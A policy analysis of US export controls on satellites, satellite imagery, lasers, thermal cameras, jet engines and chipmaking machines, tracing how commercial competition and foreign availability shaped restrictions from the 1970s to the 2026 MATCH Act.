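The transfer to the munitions list took effect on 15 March 1999. *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* also required Defense Department officials to monitor foreign launches of American satellites, at the companies' expense, unless a close ally was conducting the launch. Any American who helped investigate a failed launch elsewhere needed a State Department licence and a government monitor.

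Clinton (1998), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, promised to "minimize the potential damage" from the export provisions. His staff reportedly drafted an order that would have given Commerce a continuing role, but the chairmen of six congressional committees warned him not to violate the law. In the end, Commerce could comment on State's decisions but not veto them.

Presidents normally decide whether a dual-use product belongs under ITAR or the EAR. The act removed that choice for satellites, so a president who agreed with the industry could no longer move them to the EAR, as Clinton had in 1996. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), satellites became the only dual-use items that the law required officials to treat as arms.

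The companies later settled the government's charges:

| Year | Company | Conduct | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lockheed Martin | Assessing a Chinese rocket motor in 1994 | $13 million |
| 2002 | Loral | The Intelsat 708 review | $20 million |
| 2003 | Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business | Both failure reviews and other activities | $32 million |

The settlements totaled $65 million, including money each company would spend on its own compliance. The total was about a third of the $200 million price of Chinasat-8, which Loral never received permission to export. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without bringing charges.

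Hughes also lost a $450 million satellite project for a group of Asian investors, many of them Chinese state bodies. The administration refused the licence in February 1999 because it feared the Chinese military would use the satellite. Commerce still handled satellite licences then, so the government could block a sensitive sale even under the looser rules.

### Designing out American parts

A single ITAR part put a whole satellite under American control, so Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer, began designing satellites without such parts. It began marketing them as "ITAR-free" in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. Alcatel Space's successor, Thales Alenia Space, later sold two satellites with no American parts to Eutelsat, a Paris-based operator. The trade magazine Via Satellite reported in 2011 that the absence of American parts gave Eutelsat the option of a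 Chinese launch.

Designing out American components was difficult. Astrium, the other large European manufacturer, told the magazine that it would have to accept lower quality if it gave them up, and it saw ITAR-free satellites as a niche. According to Hoffner, State Department investigators found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable model sold as ITAR-free, had always contained controlled American parts. Some American suppliers had failed to get licences. By 2013 Thales had abandoned its ITAR-free line.

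The threat was still serious for American companies that made parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) surveyed thousands of companies and other organisations. According to Hoffner's summary, 257 of them said export controls had encouraged foreign customers to design out or avoid American products. A small supplier could lose this business without being refused a licence, because the customer had chosen another part before anyone applied for one.

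### How much business did American companies lose?

*The effects of export control on the space industry*, an essay in the online magazine The Space Review, put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83% on average before 1999 and 50% afterwards. It estimated that American manufacturers had lost $2.5 billion to $6.0 billion in sales, and that Alcatel's market share had grown from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

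The essay's estimate of lost sales is based on a small number of satellites. It includes at least six that Chinese operators had ordered from European and Israeli suppliers, plus three to six other contracts that American companies had reportedly avoided bidding for. The top of the range is the price of 12 satellites at $500 million each. But the essay's price of $200 million to $500 million per satellite appears to include launch and insurance, which are not income for the satellite maker. The estimate also assumes that American companies would have won every order.

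The essay says that no Chinese operator had chosen a satellite subject to American export rules since 1999. That is true only if Hong Kong operators don't count as Chinese. Kan lists orders from two Hong Kong companies that Chinese state firms partly owned. One ordered a satellite from Hughes in 2000, and an American rocket launched it in 2003. The other ordered one from Loral in 2001.

ITAR-free satellites also can't explain much of Alcatel's growth. The first of them flew in 2005, and satellite makers' revenue is normally counted in the year of launch. If the essay measured market share by revenue, these satellites contributed nothing to the doubling of Alcatel's share by 2004. ITAR could still have helped European manufacturers by making customers wary of American ones. According to the essay, Arabsat and Canada's Telesat chose Astrium over American manufacturers for this reason.

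Estimates of the fall in American market share differ because they count different things:

| Source | Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites | 83% before 1999 | 50% since 1999 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Satellite manufacturing revenue worldwide | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Kan, citing an industry association | American and European orders for geostationary satellites | 76% in 1997 | 45% in 2000 |

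Hoffner argues that such comparisons stop too early. The American share of revenue was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR. The recovery may have been uneven, since in 2011 Via Satellite cited industry research that put the share just above 50%.

The starting point is also misleading. A satellite usually takes at least two or three years to build and launch, so much of the revenue from 1996–98 came from orders placed before the 1996 relaxation. Hoffner concludes that American companies had dominated the market under ITAR. That is a slight overstatement, because Commerce had been licensing the simpler satellites since 1992.

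Hoffner's other explanation for the fall is the collapse of the telecommunications boom. Commercial launches worldwide dropped from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, and the satellite-phone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. Because a slump hurts every manufacturer, it reduces the American share only if it hits American manufacturers' customers hardest, which is plausible since several of the failed ventures were American. The collapse is a weaker explanation for the fall in orders between 1997 and 2000, when American manufacturers' orders fell from 19 to 13 while the percentages imply that European orders rose from about 6 to 16. However, the industry association had chosen a peak year as its starting point.

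A 2007 government study gives a lower estimate. Companies told its researchers that problems with ITAR licences had cost them an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. According to Hoffner, that was about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales. The figures came from companies that wanted looser rules, so they may be too high. ITAR probably cost American firms business, particularly parts makers and companies that sold to China, but it can't account for the whole fall in market share.

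### Why the second relaxation took 15 years

The industry's allies in Congress tried to return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department in 2000 and again in 2001. The House International Relations Committee approved the second attempt, which would have left satellites bound for Chinese rockets under the State Department. The House Armed Services Committee removed the provision in March 2002, and the full House never voted on the bill. The companies had needed to persuade only the president in 1996, but now they needed a new law, which a committee with a security mandate could block.

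The prospects for relaxing restrictions on satellites improved when Defense Secretary Robert Gates supported a broad reform of export controls that began in 2009. Congress also asked the Departments of Defense and State to assess the risks of removing satellites from the munitions list. In 2012 the two departments concluded that treating ordinary communications satellites as arms brought "no noticeable benefit to national security".

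The departments' strongest evidence concerned sales to allies. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and 4% with conditions, and denied or returned 0.3%. Licensing therefore added work and delay to sales that the government almost always allowed. The departments also argued that designing out American parts harmed US security, because the United States learned less about foreign space programmes that stopped buying from it. They acknowledged that even ordinary satellites could give a less advanced country basic military communications.

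This gave Congress a security reason to do what the industry wanted. Jeff Foust, an industry analyst, had predicted in Via Satellite that reform would never pass "on purely economic grounds". In May 2012 the House passed a defence bill containing the change, though The Space Review noted that earlier failures had left some observers sceptical. The final act, for the 2013 fiscal year, restored the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list.

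Hoffner thinks Congress agreed to the reform mainly because it excluded China. Kevin Wolf, then an assistant secretary of commerce, later recalled that keeping the Chinese embargo was one of the legal conditions. Hoffner also points to falling defence budgets, which made the industry more dependent on commercial sales. The deepest cuts Hoffner cites came in 2013, after Congress had passed the act, but the Pentagon was already cutting its satellite spending in 2011.

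### What stayed restricted

Control over exports of most commercial communications satellites and their parts moved to the Commerce Department on 10 November 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* (2014), the rules kept help with fitting a satellite to a rocket and analysing a failed launch under ITAR. An American engineer who wanted to carry out a review like those by Loral or Hughes would still need the State Department's permission, even if exporting the satellite no longer required it.

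The reform also kept American parts off Chinese rockets. The EAR's 25% allowance for American content now usually covers European satellites, but it does not apply to sales to China. The Departments of Defense and State gave the example of a European satellite containing a single American connector designed for satellites. Sending it to China would require an American licence, which officials would be expected to refuse. Separately, the sanctions Congress imposed after Tiananmen bar the launch of American-made satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president grants a waiver.

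Hoffner found in 2020 that American space companies still could not do business in China, and questioned whether excluding them still served a purpose now that China's space industry was so advanced. The 2014 reform changed little for European manufacturers that want a Chinese launch, because they still have to build their satellites without American parts.

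## Satellite images, lasers and thermal cameras: limits tied to what foreign firms sell

The 2014 reform covered the export of satellites. Separate rules limit the images that American companies may take from orbit and sell, and since 2020 officials have based those rules largely on what foreign companies already offer. Lasers and thermal cameras come under ordinary export controls, but their makers have also argued that limits on American products mainly help foreign competitors.

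### How sharp an image companies may sell

An image's ground resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. A car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres is smaller than one pixel in a 10-metre image, but it covers about two pixels in a 2-metre image and about 90 in a 30-centimetre one. Delay matters as much as resolution, according to New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026). A week-old picture of a parked truck is little use for targeting it, because the truck may have moved.

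The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 created the current licensing system, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs for the Commerce Department. No private imaging satellites existed at the time. But according to the blog Naval Gazing (2025), France had been selling 10-metre images since the mid-1980s, and Russia, short of cash, began selling metre-scale ones in the mid-1990s. In March 1994 President Clinton issued a directive that let American companies sell sharp images around the world. In return, the government kept the power to stop them from imaging an area in a crisis, a power that became known as shutter control.

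The limit on ordinary optical images then loosened in steps.

| Date | Sharpest optical images the government would license for sale |
|---|---|
| 1994 | About 1 metre |
| 2000 | 0.5 metres, after a 24-hour delay |
| June 2014 | 0.4 metres |
| February 2015 | 0.25 metres |
| July 2020 | No general limit |

American companies were seldom behind their foreign rivals in this market, though for a few years they were only level. The American satellite GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could capture details as small as 0.41 metres, but its owner had to coarsen the images to half a metre for most customers. By 2012, half-metre images from France's Pléiades satellites were on sale. After DigitalGlobe, the largest American company, won a looser limit in 2014, its next satellite put the Americans ahead again.

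Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night. In 2020 American licences still barred radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies sold them at 0.24 metres. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the NOAA rule that ended the limit, gives both figures.

### The special limit on Israel

Congress added a stricter limit for Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the defence act for 1997, allows American companies to sell images of the country only if they are no more detailed than images already on sale from other commercial sources. The US government had recently declassified pictures from its early spy satellites. According to EAMENA, an archaeology project that campaigned to relax the limit, this alarmed Israeli officials and led to lobbying in Washington.

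Officials set the limit at 2 metres and left it there until 2020. Yet *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (Zerbini and Fradley, 2018) found that foreign companies had been selling sharper images of the area since 2012. NOAA reviewed the market in 2018 but didn't change the limit. By 2020 it had concluded that images sharper than 2 metres were "readily and consistently" available from foreign operators and resellers, the trade publication SpaceNews reported. Since 2018, resellers had made some foreign images much easier to buy.

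In July 2020 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, which allowed 25 times as many pixels for the same area of ground. An Israeli defence official warned of a possible security risk, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). By then foreign suppliers were already selling such images, so the old American limit blocked only buyers who would not use a foreign supplier.

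The amendment had tied the limit to foreign sales from the beginning, but the limit still lagged behind them. The government had to check the market and decide that a foreign product was available enough to count, which took eight years.

### The 2020 rule

NOAA applied a similar test to the whole industry in 2020. Its first draft of the rules, published in 2019, sorted satellites by their risk to national security. Companies complained that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk, and many of the 27 comments said the draft was so rigid that it could set the industry back. NOAA dropped the risk categories and adopted an approach proposed by several commenters and its own advisory committee. The Space Review called the result a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

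| Tier | Who else can supply comparable images? | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign sources | The minimum the law requires, with no shutter control |
| 2 | Only other American companies | Shutter control, and limits on photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | As for Tier 2, plus temporary conditions |

The temporary conditions normally last one year, with up to two one-year extensions. After that, they can be prolonged only if the secretary of defense or the secretary of state personally requests it. A satellite can also move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 once a foreign competitor catches up. The Defense and State Departments can argue for a different tier, but the initial tier depends on what is available on the market.

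NOAA reasoned that a limit on American images protects nothing if an adversary can buy the same images elsewhere. It counted about 29 foreign imaging systems in 2006 and more than 250 that had begun operating or entered planning since. Wilson (2021) cites an Air Force report showing that the number of non-American reconnaissance and imaging satellites tripled in the decade to 2018. NOAA also argued that raising a limit only after foreigners had passed it would guarantee that American companies were "no better than tied for first place". It therefore wanted the armed forces to use the temporary period to learn how to protect themselves from a new kind of image, which they would eventually have to do anyway.

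This concession to the market is more explicit than any the government made on computers. NOAA's argument is strong for images that many foreign companies sell, but weaker when only one or two do, because Washington may be able to persuade them to hold images back.

### The Iran war of 2026

The government has never formally used shutter control, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with one-metre resolution. KeepTrack reports that the first payment was about $1.9 million and that the satellite company's government affairs director called the deal "a wonderful business transaction".

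In the Iran war the government relied on requests. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days news organisations were using images from Planet Labs, a California company with more than 200 satellites, to show damage to American bases and to an Iranian school. Planet then restricted access in stages:

| Date | Planet's restriction |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
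| 10–11 March | Delay extended to 14 days and widened to include Iran |
| 4 April | Images taken since 9 March withheld indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Early July | About 250,000 of the withheld images released |

Planet said it had chosen the March delays itself after consulting experts inside and outside the government. It said it made the April decision because the government had asked all American suppliers to voluntarily withhold images. Vantor, its main American competitor, said the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). But Vantor was already limiting access under its own policy.

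Both companies had commercial reasons to cooperate with the restriction. The US government is their largest customer, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* opinion piece. Defence and intelligence work was also Planet's fastest-growing business. In the encryption dispute, by contrast, large private customers gave companies a reason to fight the government.

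The security benefit is hard to establish. Officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets, but CJR reported in May that there was no evidence Iran had used images from an American supplier. Iran had its own satellite, bought from a Chinese company in 2024, and published pictures of its strikes on American bases. Also in May, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran. Sam Lair, a weapons researcher quoted by CJR, thought that a two-week delay was enough to stop anyone using the images for targeting, and that an indefinite delay probably had more to do with embarrassing revelations.

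Journalists bought images from Airbus and from Asian and South American operators, or used the European Union's free but coarser Copernicus images. Kevin O'Connell, who once ran the Commerce Department's space office, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing. NOAA had predicted this in 2020. But some foreign suppliers cooperated with the United States. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that by mid-July European controls had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request.

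The restrictions also covered places far from the fighting with Iran, including Gaza and southern Lebanon. By November Planet had restored only part of its Middle East service. The House Intelligence Committee had asked defence and intelligence officials for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government, which could turn informal pressure into longer-lasting rules.

### Lasers: wavelength, power and pulse

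The same kind of laser can weld a car door or damage a missile's sensor, so the Commerce Department's list controls lasers by several properties at once. Wavelength helps determine what the light can pass through and which sensors it can affect. Average power determines how much heat the beam delivers over time. Pulsed lasers also need a limit on peak power, because delivering energy in a very short burst makes the beam far more intense. For example, a laser that fires 100 pulses a second, each carrying a thousandth of a joule and lasting a billionth of a second, has an average power of a tenth of a watt but a peak power of a million watts.

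Civilian industries need many of the same properties, and officials have set the limits to accommodate them. Telephone and internet companies use small semiconductor lasers to send data through glass fibre. For the most precise type, controls start at 1.5 watts for wavelengths up to 1,510 nanometres and at 0.5 watts for longer wavelengths. A typical data transmitter emits a few thousandths of a watt, far below either limit. Factories need much more power to cut steel, so the list exempts some industrial lasers of between 2 and 6 kilowatts if the whole machine weighs more than 1,200 kilograms. An army would have trouble mounting a machine that heavy on a vehicle.

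A newer conflict arose over lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Developers of self-driving cars were adopting it while the Obama administration was moving many products from ITAR to the EAR. But in May 2015, the State Department proposed to define many lasers, lidar systems and infrared sensors as arms based on their technical performance, regardless of whom they were designed for.

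Manufacturers and researchers objected that the proposed limits would cover products already in commercial use. As with satellites, a single part could have brought the whole product under ITAR, so a car fitted with a listed lidar would have needed an arms export licence. Universities might have needed licences to share related know-how with foreign students.

The department published a narrower proposal in February 2016 and a final rule that October. For general lidar systems, the final rule replaced many of the technical limits with a test of whether the maker designed the system specially for a military user. If so, the rule treats it as arms. A lidar developed for both civilian and military customers does not meet that test, even if it performs as well as one designed for the military.

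That solved the car makers' problem, but it made the classification depend on the designer's intentions, which a competitor or a foreign army can ignore. In January 2017 the State Department asked the public for alternatives to the test. The episode fits the prediction that companies do well while a control remains a technical matter for specialists. Few people outside the optics industry followed the dispute, and the department changed its proposal without a fight in Congress like the one over satellites.

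### Thermal cameras and the 9-hertz limit

Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they work in darkness and through smoke. Early models needed cooling to very low temperatures. In the 1980s American companies, with money from the Pentagon, developed the microbolometer, a sensor that works without cooling. Each of its pixels warms slightly when infrared radiation reaches it, and the camera measures the resulting change in the pixel's electrical resistance. The microbolometer eventually made thermal cameras cheap enough for electricians and firefighters.

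The main American control exempts thermal cameras that produce no more than nine images a second. Ordinary video runs at 25 to 60 images a second. A vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves about 3 metres between images at the slower rate, but less than half a metre at 60 images a second. A slow camera is therefore adequate for finding a leak in a roof but awkward for aiming a weapon at a moving target.

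Manufacturers designed products to fit the exemption. They offered many cameras in a fast version that needed a licence and a slow one that they could export almost anywhere without one. In 2014 the American company FLIR began selling a thermal camera that attached to a phone for about $350, with a frame rate just under 9 hertz. Exporters still need a licence for a slow camera if they know that a foreign military will use it.

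Car makers needed faster images to warn drivers about pedestrians, so they got a separate exemption. It covers driver-assistance cameras for ordinary passenger vehicles, provided the camera stops working when removed from the car. This condition lets civilian buyers have the full frame rate while making the camera much less useful to anyone who wants it for a weapon.

In May 2009 the Commerce Department also dropped the licence requirement for many faster cameras going to 36 friendly countries. The exemption covered cameras with frame rates of up to 60 hertz and no more than 111,000 pixels. That included a common sensor size of the time, 320 by 240 (76,800 pixels), but not the next standard size, 640 by 480 (307,200 pixels).

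By then American companies had serious foreign competition. The French company ULIS, founded in 2002 to make microbolometers, supplied camera makers around the world and became part of Lynred in 2019. Chinese camera makers at first relied heavily on imported sensors, including French ones, then learned to make their own. One of them, Raytron, reported revenue of about 0.7 billion yuan in 2019 and 3.6 billion yuan (about $500 million) in 2023. FLIR was still much larger, reporting about $1.9 billion in 2020, though both companies' figures include other products.

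Chinese makers also sold thermal cameras to Americans. Reuters reported in April 2020 that Amazon had bought 1,500 of them from Dahua, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, for close to $10 million. Amazon wanted to check its workers for fever, and the pandemic had made cameras scarce. Export controls cannot directly explain the purchase, because a company in the United States needs no export licence to buy an American camera for use there.

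### Did the limits help foreign makers?

The limit on American satellite images of Israel is the clearest case of a restriction that protected foreign sellers. From 2012 to 2020, foreign companies could sell sharper images of Israel than American companies were allowed to sell. But the market was small, and the foreign satellites photographed the whole world, so nobody needed these sales to justify building them.

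Radar images are a more important case. NOAA thought that American restrictions might have encouraged foreign competition, and said they had led some operators to set up overseas. Later events support part of this. In August 2023 NOAA lifted many of the temporary conditions on the most advanced satellites (Breaking Defense, 2023), and the American company Umbra promptly released a 16-centimetre radar image. Its satellites were evidently capable of more than its licence had allowed. Foreign competition continued, though. In November 2026 Iceye of Finland announced a satellite designed for 11-centimetre images (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*).

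Governments also pay for foreign satellites because they want images that Washington cannot withhold. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites, built in partnership with Iceye. The first was launched in August 2024, well before the Iran war, so the 2026 restrictions cannot have caused the programme, but they may lead other governments to start similar ones. When the United States suspended Ukraine's access to some American images in 2025, companies such as Vantor saw more interest from foreign governments in having their own systems.

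There is little sign of a protected market for lasers. IPG Photonics, an American company and the leading maker of industrial fibre lasers, earned more than 40% of its 2018 revenue in China. It was free to sell most of its products there, and Chinese competitors were gaining ground mainly by charging less.

Thermal cameras are an intermediate case. The 9-hertz limit comes from the Wassenaar list, so it applied to French companies as well as American ones. China does not belong to Wassenaar, so its makers could offer fast cameras without following the list. Western controls on the best sensors also gave China's army and camera companies a reason to pay for domestic production. But those controls may have slowed Chinese makers before encouraging them, and sales figures do not distinguish these two effects from those of low-cost manufacturing and a large home market.

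Chinese companies came to lead the market for car lidar even though most of it was not covered by the tighter American control. The research firm Yole estimated that one of them, Hesai of Shanghai, earned 47% of worldwide automotive lidar revenue in 2022. A foreign industry can therefore grow just as fast where American companies are free to export, so the rise of Chinese thermal-camera makers is weak evidence that the 9-hertz limit created them.

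## Jet engines and chipmaking machines: restrictions that survived commercial opposition

Many companies can make a thermal camera, but only a few can make a modern airliner engine, and only ASML can make the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Governments have kept important restrictions on jet engine and chipmaking technology despite large foreign orders. With jet engines, they allowed companies to sell the engines abroad but restricted the sharing of the know-how needed to make them.

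### The CFM56 licence

In November 1971 General Electric (GE) and Snecma, the French national engine maker, agreed to develop an engine for single-aisle airliners, according to a timeline from CFM International, the joint company they later formed. GE would supply the core, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive a turbine. GE had developed the core with government money for the B-1 bomber, which had not yet flown.

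The Nixon administration refused the export licence in 1972. GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* reports that George Shultz, the treasury secretary, objected that the sale would give a foreign government critical American-funded technology years before the B-1 entered service.

GE returned in early 1973 with a compromise, which Flanigan presented to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*. The company would send no core to France until late 1974, take charge of fitting the engine together and do the most sensitive testing in the United States. It also offered the government $20,000 for each engine sold, which it forecast would total about $80 million.

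The commercial case was that the engine would cost about $350 million to develop, which neither GE nor its American rival Pratt & Whitney would pay alone. Both also wanted foreign partners to secure foreign markets. Flanigan thought American partnerships would discourage the Europeans from forming their own engine consortium. The Defense Department preferred to refuse the licence and press for an all-American engine. It thought GE's safeguards were inadequate, and it wanted the government to receive about $100 million, half of it before any sales.

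Nixon overrode the department and approved the licence, but he accepted its point about safeguards and made approval conditional on France signing an agreement to protect the technology. He also wanted an understanding that France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. Besides GE's lobbying, the White House faced pressure from the French president, Georges Pompidou, who had taken a personal interest in the engine and discussed it with Nixon at their summit in Reykjavik in May 1973.

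Under the first export terms, GE built each core in the United States and shipped it to Snecma's plant, where it went into a locked room that even Snecma's president could not enter. GE employees attached Snecma's front and rear sections in that room before the engine came out.

By June 1999 the partners had taken orders for more than 13,000 engines worth about $65 billion, according to GE Aerospace's *CFM Marks 25th Anniversary, Delivers 10,000th Engine At 1999 Paris Air Show* (1999). GE's 1973 royalty forecast had implied sales of about 4,000. The safeguards evidently didn't put customers off, since airlines had no use for the secrets of the core.

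### Why finished engines sell but the know-how stays controlled

The most sensitive know-how concerns the hot section, which consists of the combustion chamber and the turbine just behind it. The gas there is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals. They also blow cooler air through passages inside the blade and coat the outside with ceramic. An engine that runs hotter can produce more thrust for its weight, which is useful in an airliner and even more useful in a fighter.

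A rival can buy an engine, cut a blade open and measure its shape and ingredients. But it can't learn from the blade what temperatures and timing produced the crystal, or how the factory avoids scrapping most of what it casts. A control on the manufacturing process therefore protects that knowledge even after thousands of engines have been exported. Encryption was different because anyone with the source code also had the know-how.

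The control does hinder partnerships. In March 1996, Stern forwarded President Clinton a memo from two senior advisers, Anthony Lake and Laura Tyson (Stern 1996, *Export Control Reform*). They wrote that engine makers had to form joint ventures overseas to raise capital and enter markets, and that these ventures involved sharing technology. Industry wanted the Commerce Department to handle the licences, and the Defense Department had come to accept this on certain conditions. The plan gave the president broad authority to control hot-section know-how going to any country and required a majority of the reviewing agencies to support the initial decision on a licence.

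The same memo proposed moving communications satellites to Commerce. Congress reversed that move two years later but left the engine know-how under Commerce, and in 2018 it wrote a majority-vote requirement into law. The companies still needed a licence, though from a friendlier department.

China has nonetheless acquired some American engine technology by diverting engines sold for civilian use, buying directly and entering joint ventures. In a study of the aircraft industry, the National Academies argued that much know-how spreads quickly through sales, publications and competing research, and that attempts to control the process would probably be futile. This may describe how established manufacturers learn from each other, but it fits newcomers less well. China built the C919 airliner to compete with Boeing and Airbus but still needed a Western engine for it. In April 2020, the United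 States licensed GE to export finished LEAP-1C engines for the plane, as Forecast International noted.

An earlier British sale also suggests that learning to make jet engines is slow, even with the seller's help. In the early 1970s Britain asked Washington to approve the sale of Rolls-Royce's Spey military engine to China, which CoCom's rules barred. In *Memorandum From the President's National Security Adviser (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, Kissinger thought the United States could not readily agree. Britain went ahead in 1975 with a deal that included the right to manufacture the engine, but China did not make its own version in quantity until the 2000s. Weak funding probably accounts for part of the delay.

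### What an EUV machine does, and why only ASML makes one

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate and focuses the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

*k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the chipmaker's process. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With a *k* of 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so the same formula gives about 12. The repeated exposures that Chinese chipmakers use can get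 finer features from a DUV machine, but each one adds a chance of misalignment.

Producing EUV light is very difficult. ASML's machines fire a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each one into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors, and Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source.

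ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on commercial EUV machines. ASML persisted for about two decades, with money from Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which all bought shares in the company in 2012. A new entrant would have to reproduce the work of both ASML and its specialised suppliers.

### The Dutch refusal and ASML's sales to China

The Dutch government had licensed an EUV sale to a Chinese customer in 2018. American officials first looked for a way to block it themselves. According to a January 2020 Reuters investigation, they checked whether the machine exceeded the 25% threshold for American content and found that it didn't. They therefore had to persuade the Dutch, who did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019.

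The Netherlands began requiring licences for the most capable DUV machines in September 2023, after negotiations with the United States and Japan. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States was already restricting.

ASML's sales to China nevertheless grew. China accounted for 12% to 18% of its machine sales each year from 2019 to 2022, then 29% in 2023, 41% in 2024 and about a third in 2025, according to ASML's annual results. Chinese chipmakers were buying DUV machines while they still could, and ASML had machines to spare because other customers had delayed orders. China's share has since fallen to roughly 16% of total sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), and ASML expects about 20% for the full year.

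These figures help explain why ASML could tolerate the EUV ban. It still sold many older machines to China, and during the chip shortage of 2021–22 it could not build EUV machines fast enough for its customers elsewhere. Its total sales rose from about €12 billion in 2019 to €28 billion in 2024. But the older machines also weakened the restriction, since Chinese companies used them to make some of the chips that the ban was meant to stop them from making.

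### The MATCH Act

American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's most advanced chip factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are, even if they could no longer sell that kind of equipment there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as a major gap, because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

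Members of both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close this gap. The act would also write existing American equipment controls into law, so that a president could not bargain them away. That month John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned that ASML planned to ship more DUV machines to China from the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

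If allies failed to adopt matching limits in time, the Commerce Department would use a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule lets the United States claim authority over a product made anywhere if American technology, software or equipment helped to make it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), a version offered in the House in June, would also cover foreign tools containing any amount of controlled American content. Under that version, the 25% threshold that protected ASML's sale in 2019 would no longer help the company.

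Lawmakers softened the bill as they negotiated. An early version would in effect have banned servicing at the restricted factories. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the revised text still requires a licence for servicing, but officials would no longer refuse it by default. Under Baumgartner's version, officials would still refuse equipment sales to those factories by default. The controls would lapse after five years, and factories in China already owned by foreign companies would be exempt from the countrywide limits.

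The deadline has also been shortened. Baumgartner's version gave allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days. By 4 December the deadline was 150 days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), and congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill.

The size of the concession on servicing depends on the officials who handle the applications. An administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could approve most of them. Even so, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November and promised to raise it with President Trump (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). When the bill still threatened to bar servicing, IO+ estimated that it put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

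### What kept these restrictions in place

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so a Chinese chipmaker can't buy one elsewhere. Airliner engines come from only a few groups, based mainly in the United States, Britain and France. In both cases, governments could therefore restrict the technology by agreeing among themselves, without having to stop dozens of sellers.

An airline can use a jet engine without learning how to cast its blades, so governments can allow the sale and still protect that secret. A chipmaker can also use an EUV machine without knowing how to build one, but officials worry about the chips it makes, so they have to restrict the machine itself. They have an advantage in doing so, because the buyer depends on the machine's maker for years after the sale.

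Allied agreement is the weakest of these supports. According to ChinaTalk, in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. The Dutch have negotiated over chip tools for years and have accepted the EUV ban. They now object to an American law that would override their own licensing decisions.

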